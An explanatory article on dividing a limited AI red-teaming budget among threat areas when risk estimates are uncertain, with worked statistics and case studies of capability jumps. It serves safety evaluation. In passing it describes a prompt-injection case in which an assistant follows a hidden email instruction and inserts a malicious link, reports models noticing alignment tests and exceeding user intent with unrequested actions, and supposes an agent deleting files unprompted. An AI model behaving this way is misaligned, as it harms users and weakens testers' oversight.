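# Allocating a limited red-teaming budget when the risk ranking may be wrong

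## Red-teaming budgets, threat areas and risk rankings

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) model means trying to make it do harm or reveal dangerous abilities, so as to find problems before others do. The name comes from American military war games, in which "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins on an organisation's own network, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

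Few people do red-teaming, and they often get a new model only days or weeks before its release. They therefore sort the possible harms into threat areas, such as cyberattack, biological weapons or manipulation, estimate the risk in each, and start with the highest. Because they rank the areas before testing anything, the ranking may be wrong, or it may leave out a danger altogether.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

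*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the usual exercise in four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to correct the model and test later ones. The testers work mostly through prompts, the written requests that a user sends to a model. If one wording fails, they use the model's answer to guide the next attempt. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), gives an example from their work at Microsoft. A scammer hides an instruction in an email to someone whose AI assistant summarises the inbox. The assistant follows the instruction and puts a malicious link in its summary.

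A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both approaches (a system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests). The fixed test used prompts that other AI models had written to break the model's predecessors. In the adaptive test, attackers held conversations with the model and changed their approach as it answered. At a budget of *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

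Fixed prompts make it easy to compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that fixed prompts measure only harms somebody has already defined, while red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new kinds of harm.

Clean results can also differ widely in how much evidence they provide. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model: that it answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully, or one in 2,000. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A tester who began at even odds would still give the worse hypothesis a probability of 44 percent. An attack campaign, by contrast, might succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability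 that the model is unsafe drops from 50 percent to 10. The benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds between the first two hypotheses that far.

Kaur chose the nine-in-ten and one-in-ten figures for illustration, and the result depends on the gap between them. If a campaign is equally likely to break safe and unsafe models, its failure gives no evidence about which kind a model is. Benchmarks also work well for common harms. If the question is whether the rate is one in 100 or one in 200, 138 prompts without a harmful response are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate. Neither method can guarantee that a model is safe. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none.

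### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, while a propensity test measures what the model tends to do in the situations it encounters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of finding. On capability, the two stronger models in the family could find security holes and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. On propensity, the new models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had, sometimes taking actions nobody had requested, though the rates stayed low.

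Capability tests and propensity tests need different resources. To measure capability, testers may retrain the model so that it no longer refuses, give it tools and try many ways of prompting it. OpenAI treats the resulting scores as a lower bound, because a better method might bring out more. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way, so measuring it for rare behavior takes more samples than a panel of experts could produce by hand. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 conversation turns in 100,000 would break its harassment policy.

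Red-teaming results are also harder to interpret when models recognise a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the model noticed the test less often, or that it noticed without mentioning it.

Practitioners often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, according to CSET, so a published figure for red-teaming hours may cover both kinds of work.

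### What the testing budget consists of

A testing budget consists of specialist hours, computing power, and days of access to the model. Published figures exist for all three, but rarely for the same round of testing.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, or roughly twelve hours each. Twenty-five of them, with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, tested the model on violent attack planning. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text the model reads, such as an email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 of its own experts test the model for several weeks across 18 areas of harm.

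A year later, computing power figures more prominently. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These prompts get past a model's safeguards on many different requests without being redesigned for each one. A single A100 would need 80 years to run the search. Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026.

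Computing power cannot fully replace people, because an automated search needs a definition of success before it starts, and in specialised fields automated grading often cannot establish whether the search has succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI graders adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where the researchers had to bring in specialists.

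Outside red-teamers are often limited most by how long they can access a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed to develop would have taken too long.

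A single exercise can be even shorter. In the exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers, human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

Charnock and colleagues point out that more time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix their faults, but it also ties up the developer's staff and can delay a release. A team with three days will mostly run tests it already has. Short access therefore shrinks the budget and also pushes the work towards dangers for which somebody already has a test.

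Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes all allocate red-teaming resources. Developers hold most of them and set the priorities for their own campaigns. OpenAI's first priorities for GPT-5 included violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. Outside evaluators such as Apollo allocate their own hours, but the developer decides when they have access. Government institutes depend on developers for access too, and their budgets vary widely. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Governments also direct testing towards particular areas. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US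 finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

### From risk weights to a ranking

To rank threat areas, a team gives each one a risk weight, which is the probability that the area contains a serious problem multiplied by the harm that problem would do. The team can measure harm in lives, in money or on an agreed scale, as long as it uses the same unit for every area. The numbers below are invented.

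| Threat area | Probability of a serious problem | Harm it would do | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Cyberattack | 0.30 | 50 | 15 |
| Manipulation | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |

The risk ranking lists the areas from highest weight to lowest. The least likely problem ranks first here because its harm outweighs its rarity. If the team has 100 hours and a proper test of any area takes 50, it tests biological weapons and cyberattack and spends no time on manipulation. Other formulas divide the hours more finely, but this crude rule makes the effect of a mistake easy to see.

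### Wrong order and missing dangers

Suppose the true probability for biological weapons is 0.01. Their weight falls to 10 and cyberattack moves to the top, but the team still tests both areas. Suppose instead that the team has underrated manipulation, and its harm is 40 rather than the 10 in the table. Its weight is then 20, which puts it in second place. The team has spent 50 hours on cyberattack, which has a weight of 15, and none on manipulation. Under this rule, a wrong ranking does damage only when it changes which areas the team tests.

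Risk rankings can also become outdated when the model changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A small model may not understand base64, so testing it with such instructions wastes time. A larger model may understand the instructions and follow them. A team that reuses the small model's ranking for the larger one would then be relying on a ranking that is no longer accurate.

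The model may also pose an unlisted danger, a harmful ability or behaviour that no heading in the ranking covers. For example, it might sometimes delete files it had no instruction to touch while working on a user's computer. With a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 50, this danger would have a weight of 20, more than cyberattack has in the table. With 150 hours, the team could test all three listed areas, and their order would no longer matter. But a team that tested only those areas would miss the file deletion, even with 1,500 hours.

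These two errors need different remedies. If the risks are in the wrong order, the team needs better estimates for them. It can run short trials in every area, ask other experts about the harm, and move testing hours between areas when early results contradict the estimates. These steps do not add missing risks to the list. To find those, the team needs open-ended testing, which has no set target, and testers who do not share the assumptions behind the list. CSET observes that a developer's predictions about a model's effects determine who joins the red team and which scenarios they try. Any blind spot in the predictions therefore carries over to the testing. Rules that require developers to test certain risks can lengthen the list, but they cannot show that it is complete.

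Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's team investigated a harm that was still emerging. The team suspected that newer models might be more persuasive than older chatbots. They got a model to adopt a scammer's goal, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. After describing a harm like this, a team can give it a category, estimate its weight and build a benchmark for it.

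### Exploration and exploitation

CSET compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank has to decide which intruder worries it most. To imitate burglars, the team needs lockpicks and rope. To imitate a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, it needs personnel files, and carrying lockpicks might expose the deception.

Suppose the team has ten nights and gets through a side door on the first. It could spend the other nine on doors with the same make of lock, where it will probably succeed again. This is exploitation, which means spending effort where problems are expected or have already been found. Or it could spend an evening telephoning the staff while posing as head office, with little idea of what will happen. This is exploration, which means spending effort where little is known, in order to learn whether the ranking is right. Trying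 another door is more likely to succeed on any single night, but the call can change what the team does with the remaining nights, so it is far more useful on the second night than on the tenth.

Whether the staff would open up for a convincing caller is a known unknown. The bank has the question on its list, and a few calls would go a long way towards answering it. Suppose the vault also shares a cellar wall with an empty shop, and nobody at the bank has ever thought about it. The wall is an unknown unknown, like a danger missing from a risk list. To find it, someone has to walk round the building without a particular plan, or ask the shop's landlord, who already knows about the wall. A danger is unknown only relative to the people who drew up the list. Charnock and colleagues make a similar case for outside evaluators, whose different expertise and methods can expose what a developer's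 own staff have overlooked.

The telephone calls and the walk round the building take time from the same ten nights as testing the locks. A team that plans for exploration holds back part of its budget from the ranked areas as a reserve. In the 100-hour example, a reserve of 20 hours would leave biological weapons with its full 50 and cut cyberattack to 30. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the team would have found in the last 20 hours on cyberattack.

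## Estimating the risk of each area and the error in the estimate

Suppose the team is 90 percent sure that each true risk weight is between a third and three times its estimate. With the invented estimates of 30 for biological weapons and 15 for cyberattack, the ranges are 10 to 90 and 5 to 45, so cyberattack could be the greater risk. The team can use these ranges to work out how likely that is.

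### From two ranges to the chance of a wrong order

Errors of this kind multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms. It treats each true weight as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, and the two errors as independent. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099, so each weight has a standard deviation of 1.099 / 1.645 = 0.668 on the log scale. The gap between the two weights has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.668 = 0.945. The estimated gap is the logarithm of 2, or 0.693, which is 0.73 standard deviations. The order is wrong if the true gap is smaller than the estimate by more than this amount, which has a probability of 23 percent.

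The probability that two estimates are in the wrong order is Φ(−1.645 ln *R* / (√2 ln *F*)), where *R* is the ratio between the estimates, the range for each estimate runs from 1/*F* to *F* times its value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| 90% range of each estimate | One area at 2 times the other | At 4 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to double | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |
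| A third to triple | 23% | 7% | under 1% |
| A tenth to tenfold | 36% | 24% | 12% |

The errors in the two weights are often correlated. For instance, a team that underrates the model's general ability will set both weights too low but may still get the order right. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the chance of ranking the two areas in the wrong order falls from 23 percent to 15 percent.

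A team that fully tests its two top-ranked areas loses out only if manipulation, which has an estimated weight of 5, should have ranked in the top two. The chance of that is about 14 percent if all three weights have threefold ranges.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce the ranges. The method breaks a cyber risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor, using a version of the Delphi method, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and revise. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. A team can use the same draws to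 check its ranking, by ordering the areas by risk in each draw and counting how often each area ranks high enough to be tested.

Splitting a risk into factors often shows that the final range should be wider than people first assume. If frequency, probability and harm are each independently uncertain by a factor of three, their product is uncertain by a factor of 6.7. The chance of ranking the two areas in the wrong order then rises from 23 to 34 percent.

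The ranges should also differ between areas. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that no comparable record exists. If the range for biological weapons is tenfold and the range for cyberattack stays threefold, the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is 33 percent.

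Few experts know both AI and a given threat, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to estimate risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants wanted to explore this approach, but some worried about the lack of evidence that it works. How to check the models' estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and human panels disagree so much that their estimates are an uncertain standard for comparison.

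### Two panels that erred in opposite directions

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, give an idea of how large the errors can be. The first, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The study then asked how the answer would change if AI gained each of thirteen abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. In that case, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent.

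In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, the median respondent expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' estimates, a team that still used the 0.3 percent figure would have set its weight for biological weapons five times too low, an error that a threefold range would not have covered.

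The second study concerned a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

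Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew the results. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions and the rates that the planners had assumed when choosing the trial's size.

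| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, as did four of the 77 with it. These are too few successes to establish that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The panel's forecast of 27 percent for the AI group was still clearly too high, because four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent.

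The first panel underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, and the second overestimated how much models would help a novice in the lab. These are estimates of separate steps between a model's ability and harm. A team that multiplied them together might have come close to the right answer by luck because the errors offset each other. The team could not have corrected both estimates by adjusting them in the same direction. Widening the range is safer, particularly where a test score is used to estimate what people could do with the model.

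Specialists made the error too. The virologists' median estimates were furthest from the results and the superforecasters' were closest, but the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy. A team whose panel has only subject experts could add a few people with good forecasting records at little cost.

The second panel also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the spread narrowed. By then o3 had passed the virology test, a result that the experts in the first study had associated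 with a risk of 1.5 percent. The two panels are only loosely comparable, since they contained different people and faced slightly different questions. But the comparison gives a reason to be wary of conditional forecasts, because people may say that a result would raise their estimate fivefold and then not raise it when the result arrives.

### How quickly the laboratory evidence ages

Tests on a computer show a much larger effect than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. A team will therefore estimate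 the effect of AI at about fourfold if it relies on written work, but at about 1.4-fold if it uses the central estimate from the laboratory trial.

The laboratory figure is closer to the harm in question, but it partly reflects mistakes by models that have since been replaced. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished, which suggested that most lacked the hands-on skill. But many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. People who picked the right fragments may also have been better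 at laboratory work, so that rate would not necessarily apply to everyone. Even so, bad advice from the models was part of the obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' panel expected the success rate with AI to be 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The reanalysis and the first panel's record of predicting the pace of progress are both reasons to doubt that the rise will be so slow.

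Developers' own assessments have changed too. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Current models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real experiments and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent met 41 percent of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints led the agents to use knowledge they had failed to apply, so a skilled user might get considerably more from them than the score suggests.

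Repeating the laboratory trial for every model would be impractical. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run it. Developers released four new frontier models during that time. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests. Between trials, a team can keep the last result as its central estimate and widen the range around it with each new generation of models, mostly upwards, because newer models are likely to help more.

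### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Suppose five areas all have a true risk weight of 10, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The area ranked first will usually be there because its error was large and positive. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 10 + 3 × 1.163, or about 13.5. With ten areas, it would average about 14.6.

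The same reasoning applies to the lowest of the five estimates, which averages 6.5. If the team drops that area to save time, it drops one whose risk it has probably underrated. In the top-ranked area, the team will tend to find less than it expected and may wrongly attribute the difference to the model's safeguards.

The effect is much larger with the threefold ranges used earlier. If five areas each have a true weight of 10 and the errors are lognormal, the highest of the five estimates averages about 24.

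Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the mean before comparing them. The corrected value is

mean + *k* × (estimate − mean), where *k* = (variance of the true risks) / (variance of the true risks + variance of the errors).

If the areas' true risks differ a lot and the estimates are accurate, *k* is close to 1 and the estimates barely change. If the areas all have the same risk, *k* is 0 and every estimate becomes the mean of 10, which is correct in the first example.

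The team can use the spread of its risk estimates to gauge how much the true risks vary. Suppose the five estimates are 17, 11, 10, 9 and 3. Their mean is 10 and their variance is 25. Errors with a standard deviation of 3 account for 9 of that variance, which leaves 16 for real differences, so *k* is 16/25, or 0.64. The corrected weights are 14.5, 10.6, 10, 9.4 and 5.5. The order stays the same. But if the team divides 100 hours in proportion to weight, the top area's share falls from 34 hours to 29 and the bottom area's rises from 6 to 11.

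Shrinking the estimates toward the mean can change their order when some are less reliable than others. With the mean still at 10 and the variance of the true risks still at 16, an area estimated at 18 with a standard error of 6 shrinks to 12.5, while an area estimated at 15 with a standard error of 2 shrinks only to 14 and moves ahead.

Shrinking also keeps the team from overrating areas it knows little about. A risk weight is an average over possibilities, and the average of a lognormal range lies above its middle because the upper tail is long. An area with a middle estimate of 10 and a tenfold range averages 27, while an area at 15 with a threefold range averages 19. The first area ranks higher because its range is wider, but part of that range is noise in the estimate. Suppose nine areas in ten have true weights within a factor of three of 10. If the team shrinks the logarithms of the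 estimates before taking the averages, the first area averages 12 and the second 14, so the second ranks higher.

Shrinking the estimates towards their average assumes that the areas are similar enough for each estimate to be evidence about the others. With only five estimates, the team can measure only roughly how much the areas truly differ. Someone could also object that biological weapons and manipulation have too little in common for this, and that pulling the estimate for a possible catastrophe towards the average is reckless. The team can respond by shrinking only within groups of similar dangers, or by giving the most harmful areas a higher starting mean. It should choose that mean before seeing the estimates, so that it can't pick one that preserves the ranking it already wanted.

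### What coloured matrices lose

Many organisations avoid numerical weights and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of harm along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, amber or red. Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids discard much of the information needed to set priorities.

Suppose a probability is low below 0.1 and high above 0.4, and a harm is low below 20 and high above 200. Of the three invented areas, biological weapons have low probability and high harm, cyberattack is medium on both, and manipulation has high probability and low harm. In a symmetrical grid, all three are amber, although their weights are 30, 15 and 5. If we add fraud, with a probability of 0.45 and a harm of 25, it has high probability and medium harm, so it is red. The team would test it first, although its weight is only 11,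 lower than those of biological weapons and cyberattack.

Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, less than a tenth in some cases. Matrices are least reliable when probable dangers tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as in this example, and they can then do worse than chance. Cox also noted that the colours are a poor guide to dividing resources because they don't show what a given effort would achieve in each area.

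One argument for rough categories is that precise numbers can make estimates look more certain than they are. When the middle half of an expert panel's estimates spans a factor of 200, the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 percent means little. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) for a ten-level matrix whose bands span orders of magnitude. Such bands are quick to assign, and people who would refuse to name an exact probability may be willing to choose a band.

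Tenfold bands also avoid some of Cox's objections. If each step up on either axis is a tenfold increase, the team can add the two level numbers to get a rough score for probability times harm. Two areas whose scores differ by two or more are certain to be in the right order if the team has put them in the right bands. If the scores differ by one or less, either area could be riskier. The bands can therefore separate the areas that clearly need testing from those that clearly do not, but the team needs ranges for areas near the point where the hours run out.

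A change in a verbal rating can also mean several things. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. With a numerical range, a reader could tell whether the central estimate had risen or only the upper end. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to check later. If a team predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, it knows it was wrong, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

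### Forecasting the result of a costly test

Some estimates depend on tests that a team cannot afford to run in full. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) uses trends in model capabilities to simulate how models would perform on such tests and how late a team on a limited budget would notice that a model had become dangerous.

The model starts from data on how long software tasks take a human expert. An AI model's success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is its time horizon. Bova assumes that the time horizon doubles about every seven months and that the steepness of the curve stays fixed. A full test includes tasks ranging from those the AI model would pass 90 percent of the time to those it would pass 10 percent. Bova also found that the cost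 of running a task roughly doubles when its length doubles.

If a full test needs tasks lasting from 1 to 64 hours, spread evenly over the doublings in length, its cost is proportional to 64 − 1 = 63. Bova assumes that a team short of money drops the longest tasks first. Half the budget then pays for tasks up to 1 + 31.5 = 32.5 hours, so the team loses only the last doubling. A tenth of the budget pays for tasks up to 7.3 hours, so the team loses just over three doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the assumed rate.

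Bova simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030 and compared two ways of scoring them. The danger threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days. The first method estimated the model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the results, and it detected on time that the model had crossed the threshold, even with large budget cuts. The second method added up the tasks that the model had passed, giving more weight to harder ones. It detected the crossing late, and sometimes never, unless the budget was nearly complete.

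The first method succeeded partly because Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve and then fitted a logistic curve to them, so performance on short tasks was bound to predict performance on long ones well. Bova notes that the curve's steepness varied considerably between models in the real data. If a real model does better on long tasks than its performance on short ones suggests, the fitted curve will miss this. The delay in the second method depends heavily on dropping the hardest tasks first. A team worried about one threshold could instead skip the easy tasks and spend its budget on a few near the threshold.

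Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute gives some support to the assumed rate of progress. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and treated that as an upper bound on the doubling time. Over two years, the time horizon grows by a factor of 10.8 with a seven-month doubling time and 8 with an eight-month one, a small difference compared with the other errors here. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow by a factor of 64. A smooth trend also does not account for sudden jumps, such as the one in cyber ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

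The cost assumption fits automated software tests, where most of the expense is computing power, but not the laboratory trial, where most of the costs were fixed and, according to METR, adding another AI model would have been straightforward. Task length is also a poor measure for some dangers. No manipulation task is obviously equivalent to a 12-day programming job, and the trial's participants struggled with tasks on which the models had scored high in written tests.

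For long computer tasks, a team can use the trend in time horizons to decide when to pay for the hard test. Suppose a model's time horizon is 16 hours and the threshold is 12 days, or 291 hours. The horizon must double 4.2 times to reach the threshold, which would take 29 months if it doubles every seven months and 17 months if it doubles every four. A team that is unsure which rate will hold should have the test ready within 17 months.

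## Cases in which models surprised their testers

Trend forecasts missed a jump in hacking ability in early 2026. Developers and government testers had cyberattacks on their lists of risks but misjudged how capable the next model would be. In other cases, testers found behaviour that nobody had listed, or their test setup contributed to the surprise.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A month earlier, the company wrote that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to take control of software) only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos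 Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so testers could not have predicted it from a list of the skills Anthropic set out to teach.

The figure of 181 measures how reliably the model finished an exploit, but not how many different flaws it could use. Anthropic's system card describes a formal version of the test with 250 trials, in which almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Across the main test and a variant with those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 used one. The test also left out some of the defences that protect a real browser.

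The usual benchmarks gave little idea of the change. Mythos Preview solved everything it was given on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so the score could not show the limit of its ability. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The team learned more by giving the model real programs in an isolated environment and asking it to find flaws. A previously unreported flaw could not have been in the training data, so finding one was evidence of skill rather than memory.

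The search was cheap compared with weeks of expert work. About a thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, a team that pays for 100 runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and a team that pays for 1,000 will still miss it about 37 percent of the time.

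To avoid wasting runs, the team had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, and started with the highest-rated files. These ratings can be wrong in the same ways as a ranking of threat areas, but checking a low-rated file costs only about $20, whereas checking a neglected threat area can take weeks.

In the earlier invented example, a jump like this might raise the probability for cyberattack from 0.3 to 0.9. Its risk weight would then rise from 15 to 45, above the 30 for biological weapons. A team with 100 hours would have tested both areas anyway. But if it spent its 50 cyber hours on the old benchmarks, it would get near-perfect scores and learn little about what the model could do to real software.

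Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this decision. Anthropic had tested cyber abilities separately and acted on what it found. It also reported that, late in the evaluation, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

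### Outside estimates of the jump

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts, but could not finish a second range, which simulates industrial equipment.

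AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. A team that had tested only the earlier version would have concluded that the second range was too hard for Mythos Preview. Neither range had active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected network.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate gives 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

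AISI could not measure accurately how far the two models had exceeded them, because its test had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Results from the next model, Claude Mythos 5, give a little evidence for an isolated break, since Anthropic found that it scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit writing.

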